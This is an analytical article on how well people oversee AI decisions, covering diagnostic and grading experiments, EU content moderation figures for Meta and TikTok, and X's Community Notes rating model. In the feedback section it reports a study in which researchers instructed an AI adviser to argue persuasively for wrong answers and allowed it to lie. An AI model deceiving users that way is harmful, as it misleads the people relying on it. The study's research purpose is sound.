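The teachers each judged one score, whereas *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a system they have been using breaks down. Its 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was an AI system with 96% accuracy. The researchers had chosen the recommendations themselves, so that they were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten,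 the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. From the second block onwards, they did worse with the system than participants did without it, although they didn't follow it blindly, which would have given them 0% in the last block. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

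Half of the participants had to classify each recording and rate their confidence before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected that forming an opinion first would protect them. In the last block, however, this group's final answers were 52% correct, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. Some of the participants who answered first had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

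The reason may be that the doctors doubted themselves before they doubted the system. As the system got worse, their confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the system, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. If a doctor believes that a system is 96% accurate and is never told who was right, each disagreement looks like the doctor's own mistake.

With only 24 people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, and real malfunctions are usually less drastic. The study is also weak evidence about specialists. More than a third of its "physicians" were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience did not affect the results, but with so few of them the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

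### Experts compared with novices

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest evidence that experience helps, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

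| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, all three groups looked equally good. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The groups were small, and wrong suggestions were probably much more common than with a product in clinical use, so these results don't predict how often radiologists miss errors at work.

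Later comparisons are less favourable to experts. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians decided whether to give a made-up treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked moderately well, and equally for both groups, in one experiment and didn't work at all in the second. The physicians could see how patients fared, but they trusted the AI's classifications in both experiments and failed to notice that the treatment was useless in the second. Digital Health Insights reports that an earlier study by the same team found very similar results with lay people.

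Medical training was not much use here because the drug was made up. The task was to learn from a series of outcomes, which doctors may do no better than anyone else. The radiologists, by contrast, could use their own knowledge of what cancer looks like.

Knowledge may also affect how people interpret a machine's explanations. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) gave 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians an AI that diagnosed skin conditions, with various kinds of explanation. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Digital Health Insights reports that explanations written by a language model did not necessarily make the physicians more accurate, but did give them a better sense of when they were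 right.

The premise that specialists resist the machine better is therefore only partly true. Expertise seems to help when it lets the reviewer see what is wrong with a particular answer, but it doesn't seem to make people harder to mislead in general. Even the best radiologists deferred too much. To learn how well a specialist will catch AI errors, an employer should test them with the AI's wrong answers on the screen, as at work. Their scores on the same cases without the AI would probably be too high.

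### Specialists who trust it too little

Specialists also reject correct AI outputs. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. According to Wharton Human AI Research, the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as an independent second opinion, although the AI often used the same evidence they did.

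*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) reports on five cardiologists who read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. On their own, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they had its help. Most of their errors were on a type of severe case with less obvious signs, and these errors persisted despite the AI's prompts.

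Other experts redo the task themselves rather than rely on the machine's work. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 people who had marked student work in computer science or psychology. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. One complained, "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," and some felt bored or useless.

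Re-marking every answer provides a check that the AI hasn't influenced, if the reviewer ignores its mark until the end. But it saves no labour, and these experts agreed afterwards that they could not have finished that way. They suggested focusing on answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and cases where a harsh mark would make a student fail. The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, so it isn't clear whether these selective checks would work better.

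Making reviewers more suspicious would not solve both problems, because they would reject even more correct answers. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't teach them which answers to doubt.

### Accountability

If diffused responsibility is part of the problem, holding reviewers accountable for the outcome should help. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments held some reviewers accountable and not others.

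Goulas and colleagues asked teachers to rate the grader's ability and its responsibility for its decisions. Their analysis suggests that teachers left more of a harsh AI mark in place when they saw the AI as able and responsible. Perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added. The teachers also answered the questions after giving their marks, so they may have been justifying marks they had already given. The explanation based on ability is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI ones.

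The researchers recommend that AI tools signal competence and accountability, so that teachers examine their advice as critically as a colleague's. By their own analysis, though, those signals could make teachers less likely to correct a harsh mark. Telling reviewers that the final decision is theirs would probably be safer. One participant in the marking workshops felt more secure because they could share responsibility with the AI, but feeling secure may not make reviewers more careful.

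Accountability also has a price. By Cachon's argument, employers would have to offer larger rewards or penalties as errors become rarer.

### Feedback

Reviewers might learn when to distrust a system if someone told them when it had been wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

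In the first two experiments, the last discussion covered a question the student felt unsure about. With no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier discussions still persuaded 89% of students, compared with 90% for an assistant that had been right every time. When students learned the correct answer after each discussion, the consistently wrong assistant still persuaded 61%.

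The third experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. Each student's last discussion with the assistant was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students then gave up their correct answer.

| Assistant's record in the first four discussions | With feedback | Without feedback |
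|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. With feedback, the students became much more resistant to the assistant that had always been wrong, but also more willing to believe a false answer from the one that had always been right.

That second effect matters for AI review because most systems in use are right far more often than wrong. Reviewers who get accurate feedback on ordinary work would mainly learn that the system is reliable, which could make them less likely to catch its next error. Telling them promptly which planted errors they missed might counteract this, though these experiments did not test it.

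The students were harder to persuade of false answers than true ones. In early discussions without feedback in the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer, but only 48% when it argued for a false one. They often sensed that a particular claim was wrong, but didn't become more sceptical of the assistant. Even students who got feedback couldn't tell whether a bad assistant was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose, and rated the two explanations about equally likely.

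Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate in it, but they were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted somewhat better. Few participants claimed advanced knowledge, so the results are weak evidence about professionals. The assistant was also unusually dangerous, since the researchers had told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers given the same instructions 65% of the time.

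### Hiding the AI's answer

The heart-sound participants who judged first could still change their answers. A stricter approach is to record the person's judgment and never show them the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this where a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

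The researchers calculated how this would have worked by recombining more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it did better on all ten datasets. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

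People who saw the AI's advice used it poorly. When it contradicted their first answer, they switched 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They were a little better than chance at knowing when to switch, but mostly they kept their own answer. The heart-sound participants deferred to the AI too often, perhaps because they believed their system was 96% accurate.

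However, the method is worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the method's final answers were right about 12 percentage points less often than those of people who saw the advice, and 17 points less often than those of people working alone. When the first person correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person supported them only 47% of the time, because the cases that misled the AI tended to mislead people too. The method did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

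An organisation whose main aim is to catch errors could keep the AI's answer hidden from reviewers and send each disagreement to someone with the time and tools to investigate, instead of settling it by a single extra vote. Judging from the figures, when the AI was wrong, people working alone were right about 5 points more often than people who saw its advice. This gain is modest, and much smaller than the one Shi and colleagues found for unaided lay raters. People working alone also wrongly disagreed with the AI more often, by about the same margin. In these datasets, about a third of all cases would have needed investigation.

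Berger and colleagues also grouped people by their accuracy without AI in the five datasets that allowed it. The method improved results over showing people the advice by 8 points for the least accurate third and 1.9 points for the most accurate third. Results improved further when the second person was highly accurate. The researchers therefore suggest giving the second position to scarce senior staff, who would see only cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. They would not see errors that both had made.

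## What paid content moderation shows about review staff

Content moderation is the job of deciding which posts break a platform's rules or the law. Large social media platforms already divide this work much as Berger and colleagues suggested. Software judges most posts, users report posts it missed or object to its decisions, and paid staff settle many of the disputes. Software now makes most removals, so a good part of the staff's work is reviewing AI decisions. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest companies to publish figures on their moderators, the accuracy of their automated systems and the decisions they reverse.

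### One post's route through Facebook

Suppose a customer in Germany writes on Facebook that a local shop sells stolen bicycles. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, describes how Meta might handle the post. Software compares it with material that Meta has already found to break its rules, and AI models estimate how likely it is to break one. They can remove the post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a human reviewer. Reviewers get severe or fast-spreading posts first.

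The bicycle post looks like an ordinary complaint, so the software would probably leave it up. The shop's owner then reports it as defamation. A reviewer first checks the post against Meta's rules. If it breaks none of them, the reviewer uses the owner's report to consider whether it is illegal. Reviewers who handle defamation have separate training, and they may need guidance from specialised staff on harder cases. The customer can appeal if Meta removes the post, and the owner can appeal if Meta leaves it up. Whoever loses may be able to go to the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, to an independent dispute body or to a court.

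In those six months, Meta removed 23.8 million items (excluding advertisements and items for sale) from Facebook in the EU, 81% of them automatically. The automated share was 99% for spam, but only 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement, where the meaning of a post depends more on its context. People reviewed all the notices of illegal content that users submitted, except duplicates, which received the same decision as the original.

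Users can also flag a post for breaking Facebook's rules without claiming it is illegal. The report doesn't give the number of removals that began this way, so users probably find more cases than the figures for illegal content suggest.

### Flags from users and from trusted flaggers

The DSA gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has recognised as experts in illegal content. On Facebook, Meta acted on a much larger share of their notices than of ordinary users'.

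| Who sent the notice | Notices | Led to removal or restriction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 653,888 | 126,561 | 19% |
| Trusted flaggers | 401 | 317 | 79% |

The second row leaves out 339 trusted-flagger reports that Meta could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram because of a technical fault. None led to a removal. If all 339 concerned Facebook, the trusted flaggers' share would fall to 43%, still more than twice the users' share.

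The two groups also report different things. Almost two thirds of the trusted flaggers' notices concerned fraud and scams, and Meta acted on 87% of those. Defamation made up 29% of ordinary users' notices, and Meta acted on 16% of those. A reviewer can often recognise a scam from the advertisement itself, but can't easily check whether a shop accused of selling stolen bicycles really sells them. Part of the gap therefore comes from the kind of case rather than the reporter's skill.

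An unsuccessful notice isn't always a false alarm, because the shop's owner may be right but unable to prove it. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites research showing that reporting forms often ask users to classify content in legal terms, although most users have no legal training. The law firm Slaughter and May reports a preliminary finding by the European Commission that Meta's mechanisms for reporting illegal content and challenging its decisions do not comply with the DSA. Better forms might raise the success rate of the same users.

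Despite their low success rate, ordinary users sent about 400 times as many successful notices as trusted flaggers did. Trusted flaggers are few, and the title of *There is literally zero funding* (2026), a study of their role, suggests that they are short of money. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) records only 82 reports from them in the first half of 2025. It makes sense for a platform to read trusted flaggers' notices first, but if it read only those, it would miss most of the illegal content that people report.

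### Who the reviewers are

Meta's reviewers come from varied backgrounds and often specialise in a policy area or a region. Those who judge allegedly illegal content receive several weeks of training. Meta says it tests reviewers regularly and audits random samples of their decisions. The research on forensic examiners would support both practices. But Meta doesn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the reviewers are.

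The DSA requires no minimum number of staff. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (2025), the Commission says the law has no specific rules on resources for moderation. Platforms must enforce their rules diligently and have qualified staff to ensure fair decisions on complaints. The largest platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, so their staffing can be compared with the number of users.

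The table below does this for six languages, based on users in the countries where each is the main language. The last column shows how often Meta reversed automated decisions on Facebook content in each language.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Reviewers per million users | Automated decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (Germany and Austria) | 635 | 37.1 million | 17.1 | 18.5% |
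| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 9.4 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 5.5 | 9.7% |
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 24.3 | 6.8% |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 5.0 | 8.0% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 2.7 | 10.2% |

German had about six times as many reviewers per user as Latvian. These reviewers also cover Instagram, so the real ratios are lower for every language. Croatian had more reviewers per user than German, so small languages don't always have less coverage. But the ratios don't show whether a team is large enough to keep one desk staffed around the clock. That takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, and Latvian had three reviewers. Maltese had one and Irish had none. Kroet (2024) reports that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to either language in the first half of 2024.

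Meta can use about 4,600 more reviewers around the world for nudity and other content where language matters little. Posts that depend on slang, irony or local politics still need reviewers who understand them.

Total staff numbers can also make a language look better staffed than it is. Spanish and Portuguese accounted for 5,199 of the 7,932 reviewers that Meta listed for EU languages, but those teams also cover the rest of the world. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared staffing with estimates of how much people post in each language and found that Spanish and Portuguese had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

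### What the accuracy figures measure

In February 2026, the platforms published their first reports in a standard EU format, covering the second half of 2025. The format includes three scores for automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, precision is the share of removals that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that were removed. Trujillo and colleagues collected the companies' own figures.

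| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's systems missed almost half of the rule-breaking content and still scored 100% for accuracy, which can happen when very little content breaks the rules.

The three scores also make it possible to work out what share of the tested items broke the rules. Call that share *b*, precision *P* and recall *R*. Of all the items, the system misses *b*(1 − *R*) and wrongly removes *bR*(1/*P* − 1). Together these are the errors, so

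1 − accuracy = *b*[(1 − *R*) + *R*(1/*P* − 1)].

For TikTok, the part in square brackets is 0.085 and the errors are 8.2%, so *b* is about 96%. For Facebook, the part in square brackets is 0.50 and the errors must be under 0.5% for accuracy to round to 100%, so *b* is under 1%. Assuming that each company calculated all three scores from one set of items, TikTok tested its system almost entirely on content that broke the rules, while Facebook used a mix closer to everything people post. Their accuracy figures are therefore not comparable.

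The wording of the EU rule may have contributed to this. As *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) quotes it, the rule requires accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Recall can't be calculated from removed content alone, because it also depends on the violations that a system misses, which are still online. YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content, compared with 99.96% for advertisements, probably reflects a different way of counting. TikTok had announced 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, and the fall to 91.8% in the standard format may also be due to a change of method.

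Even a well-measured score shows only how often decisions agree with the company's policy. Suppose the shop in the example does not sell stolen bicycles. If Meta's rules allow such accusations, a reviewer who leaves the post up has applied the policy correctly, even though a false statement stays online. Of the 30,336 defamation notices that Meta acted on, only 358 led it to restrict content as allegedly illegal. In the rest, it removed content for breaking its own rules.

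Policies also change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company took steps in January 2025 to allow more speech. When a company relaxes a rule, it can become an error to remove a post that reviewers were previously right to remove.

Reviewers' training affects the measurements too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, up by roughly half from 0.06–0.07%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in training and working methods that affected how reviewers labelled the samples. If an AI is judged against reviewers' labels, its score can change when their training changes.

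### Why reversals are not an error rate

Facebook users in the EU complained about 2.25 million removals of ordinary content in the first half of 2025, and Meta restored 786,034 items, or 35% of the number of complaints. People are more likely to appeal when they think a removal was unfair, so this figure can't be taken as the error rate for all removals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly, which is an error rate of 5%. If 40 of the 50 wronged authors appeal, along with 60 of the other authors, and the second review is perfect, the platform will reverse 40% of the appealed decisions.

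Dividing the restored items by all 23.8 million removals gives 3.3%, which is probably lower than the real error rate because many people don't appeal. Meta estimated that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram worldwide was a mistake in the third quarter of 2025. The period and region differ, but the comparison suggests that reversal rates can be far above or below the real error rate. Meta warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

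Reversal rates by language call for the same caution. Meta reversed 18.5% of automated decisions in German and 10.2% in Latvian, but the software isn't necessarily better at Latvian. Latvian speakers may appeal less often, or the three reviewers who handle Latvian may have found fewer of the mistakes.

Figures on reversed removals also don't count harmful posts that the platform left up. When Facebook users appealed Meta's rejection of their reports about ordinary content, Meta removed the content in about 10% of cases. Outside reviewers disagree with platforms much more often. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the DSA, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them (Euronews, 2026). People who take a case to an outside body are unusually persistent and may have stronger cases, so the 70% isn't an error rate either.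 But a company's own second reviewer may also be reluctant to contradict the first decision, as in Houston's firearms laboratory.

A platform may not act on an outside body's decision. Dispute bodies reversed 295 of the 491 Facebook decisions for which Meta received a result, but Meta reports implementing their decisions in only 32% of disputes.

### What limits staffed review

People can't look at everything on a large platform. Users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of items in a quarter. Reading 200 billion items at five seconds each would keep about 530,000 people busy full time for the whole quarter, and Meta's entire safety and security team has around 40,000 people. Staff can review content on this scale only if something else, such as software or users, selects the cases.

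Meta's DSA report doesn't give the time reviewers spend on each decision, the quotas they have to meet or the number who leave each year. Meta does give a median of 9.2 hours to act on a user's notice of illegal content and 0.9 hours to decide a complaint, but these are waiting times, and a case may spend most of that time in a queue. Decision time, quotas and turnover could all affect accuracy. A strict quota could take away a moderator's advantage, as the two-second limit did with facial examiners. Outsiders can't tell how large the effect is without figures on speed and errors together.

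Meta hires many of its reviewers through other companies, which lets it cover more languages and time zones but gives it less direct control over their working conditions. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that critics have called SAMA, Meta's longtime moderation partner in Africa, a "sweatshop" because of low pay and mistreatment. Some reviewers also have to look at graphic or disturbing material. Meta's contracts require suppliers to provide psychological support, including help at any hour, but its report doesn't show how many reviewers become ill or whether the support works.

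Moderators' exposure to such material is an argument for automation even if software is no more accurate than people. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), the journalist Charles Arthur says that human moderators may suffer trauma, while AI moderators raise concerns about lost jobs and accountability.

### Replacing moderators with AI

TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024. According to Social Media Today, TikTok's report for the first half of 2026 listed 3,738, a fall of 41%, although the company had added 64 people since its previous report. TikTok made 94.1% of its removals in the first half of 2026 without human review. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that some dismissed workers are fighting the cuts.

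Meta made its cuts later and faster. Social Media Today reports that its number of EU moderators fell by almost a quarter, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company said in June that AI already did half of its content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a narrower plan than Hutchinson's headline does, in which AI would take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year.

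Meta says the new systems are more accurate. In one of its tests, large language models beat its older software and its human reviewers at detecting people impersonating celebrities. In November 2026 the company said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. It plans to keep human experts for the most sensitive and difficult cases.

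Meta employees who spoke to the Guardian gave a different account. They said the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and takes down posts it shouldn't. They also described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff, and said users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

Both accounts could be true, because the overall number of mistakes can fall even if mistakes rise in small languages. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes equally often in every language, and AI reduces mistakes by 20% in the languages that account for 95% of decisions but doubles them in the rest. The total would still fall by 14%. To answer its critics, Meta would need to publish its results by language, along with the number and kind of cases it tested.

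Public before-and-after evidence is too weak to show whether cutting staff made moderation better or worse. Meta says its mistake rate was steady in late 2025, apart from a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives, but that was before it announced the wider use of its new systems in March 2026. Reports of hate speech on Facebook in the EU fell by about 19% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, which could mean less hate speech, weaker detection or less use of the platform. TikTok's accuracy figures from before and after the standard format don't appear to measure the same thing.

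The bug does show one risk of depending on software. A faulty system can make the same mistake everywhere at once, while a tired moderator's mistakes affect only the cases they review. A smaller staff must then handle the resulting appeals. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), York and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recall arguing in 2020 that automated moderation should be highly transparent. Results by language and regular blind tests of the AI's decisions would be useful forms of transparency.

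### How moderation differs from checking AI outputs

Platforms can rely on users to find posts that need review partly because a public post can have thousands of readers, any of whom can report it. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who asked for it and may have no reason to doubt it. If one reader in a hundred would notice and report a certain fault, a post with 1,000 readers would attract about ten reports, but a private answer would probably attract none.

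Moderators can also judge many posts, such as nudity or an obvious scam, from the post alone, but someone who checks an AI-written medical summary needs the original documents. Defamation is a closer comparison because the reviewer needs facts from outside the post, and Meta acted on only about one in six user notices about defamation.

Once moderators have identified a harmful image, software can find and remove its copies. But an AI system can repeat an error in different words to different people, so blocking one wrong answer does little to prevent the next. The developer has to find out why the system made the error.

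In moderation, someone usually has a reason to contest each kind of mistake. Whoever wrote a post can object to its removal, and whoever reported it can object if it stays up. But when a reviewer approves a wrong AI output, the user may never learn of the mistake. Restoring a post also undoes some of the harm of removing it, but if a reviewer wrongly lets an AI agent send a confidential file, an appeal can't undo the leak.

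## What Community Notes and lay fact-checking show about crowds

Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter), is the best-known test of whether a crowd can do work that platforms used to leave to professional fact-checkers. Its volunteers decide whether a post needs a correction, while content moderators decide whether it may stay up. The volunteers fall somewhere between ordinary users and lay raters. Like lay raters, they judge posts they didn't ask for, but nobody assigns them any.

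Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor who finds a post misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If the ratings are good enough, everyone who sees the post also sees the note. If they are poor, the note stays hidden, and if they are inconclusive, it is labelled "Needs More Ratings". The status can change until it locks two weeks after the note was written, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that a note can be hidden even after the public has seen it.

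X's algorithm looks for notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, an approach researchers call bridging. Contributors tend to flag and mark down content they disagree with, so if X simply counted votes, a large political camp could outvote a small one.

### The rating model

X's team introduced the model in *Birdwatch* (2022), and Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out its current form. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The model predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n* as

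*r̂* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for generosity and viewpoint.

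The algorithm infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, and in practice these viewpoints line up closely with left and right in politics. Every hour, it searches for the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the model attributes support to shared viewpoint when it can.

Under the main Community Notes model, a note must have an intercept of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further checks, to appear under a post. Since November 2025, a second model has also been able to approve notes with fewer ratings. In Laprevotte's imperfect reconstruction of the main model, only 59% of the notes that X displayed met both the intercept and viewpoint conditions.

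### A popular note that fails

Suppose 100 people of average generosity rate two notes, and the baseline is 0.2. Eighty raters have a viewpoint factor of +1 and 20 have −1. Each note gets 80 "helpful" ratings and 20 "not helpful".

Everyone in the larger camp supports the first note, and no one in the other camp does. Matching these ratings requires 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 for the larger camp and 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0 for the other, which gives *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 0.5. The second note has the support of 80% of each camp, so its ratings don't depend on viewpoint, which gives *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.6.

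| Note | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Intercept | With penalty | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.27 | No |
| Bridging | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.53 | Yes |

The fifth column shows the result of applying the penalty with the raters' values held fixed, whereas the real system fits everything together. The one-sided note also fails the viewpoint test because its factor is at least 0.5.

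The penalty has a second effect, which is to hold back notes that few people have rated. By Laprevotte's calculation, it works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings of zero. A note with *k* ratings therefore passes only if they exceed what baseline, generosity and viewpoint predict by an average of at least

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*).

The figure is 0.44 with 100 ratings and 0.76 with ten. If the baseline is 0.2, even a unanimous note can't exceed 0.8, so ten ratings are barely enough.

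This threshold protects the system from a handful of friends who approve one another's notes, but it also holds back good notes on posts that few contributors see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that had passed every other check in the main model. A third of them would have met the threshold if later raters had agreed with the earlier ones, but 44% of the older notes in that third received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day.

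### What lay raters can do with a headline

Community Notes shows how people behave when they choose which posts to check, but not how well they would judge posts chosen for them. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested a crowd on assigned articles. They used 207 news articles that Facebook's software had picked out, mostly because they were likely to be false, concerned politics or health, or were spreading fast. Each of 1,128 Americans from an online labour market rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles, spending up to half an hour on each.

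The three professional fact-checkers often disagreed. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and the average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62. Allen and colleagues used that correlation as the standard for the crowd. They drew politically balanced groups of different sizes and compared each group's average rating with the average of the three fact-checkers. When raters could see who had published the article, groups of eight reached a correlation of 0.58, which was not significantly below 0.62, and groups of 22 reached 0.66, which was significantly above it.

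This comparison favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is easier to agree with than any one of them, so it doesn't show that 22 lay people are better than a fact-checker. The same paper has a fairer benchmark. Four professional journalists checked the same articles, and their average had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the three fact-checkers. The crowd, whose members spent about 36 seconds each on a headline, came surprisingly close to the professionals but didn't match them.

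The gain from adding people also levelled off at about 26, as one would expect when raters share some of their mistakes. A crowd of that size had an AUC of 0.86 for separating articles that most of the fact-checkers called true from the rest. Converted in the same way as the face-matching scores, that AUC corresponds to catching about 45% of the untrue articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the true ones. The crowd did better on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous (AUC 0.90 to 0.92) and worse where they disagreed (0.74 to 0.78). Individual raters often misjudged headlines even when their group did well.

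Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd made up only of Democrats was not significantly more accurate than a politically balanced one. Crowds chosen for political knowledge or a habit of careful reasoning were not significantly more accurate either, although they needed only about half as many people to reach the level of agreement that the fact-checkers had with one another. Because accuracy was measured by agreement with the fact-checkers, any political lean the fact-checkers shared with one party would also look like accuracy. A balanced crowd at least makes it harder to dismiss the result as partisan.

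A correction also has to persuade people. *Trust the crowd*, a 2026 study, found that crowdsourced fact-checks lowered confidence in misinformation as much as expert ones did.

### Accurate notes on a small share of false posts

The notes that X displays seem to be mostly right, at least on one medical topic. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 analysis by Matthew Allen and others that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes at X but did not do the analysis. There is plenty of official evidence about vaccines, and notes on a breaking political story may be less reliable.

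The public never sees most notes. X displayed 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, or 10.7%. Raters rejected few of the others. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of about 30,000 health notes never got enough ratings for a verdict.

The share of false posts that end up with a note is a more useful measure than the display rate, since a low display rate would matter little if the hidden notes were unnecessary. This share is the nearest equivalent to a hit rate. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined posts that the news agency AFP had debunked and found that 20.5% of those on X carried a note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a worse result from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that 93.1%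 of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections had no note.

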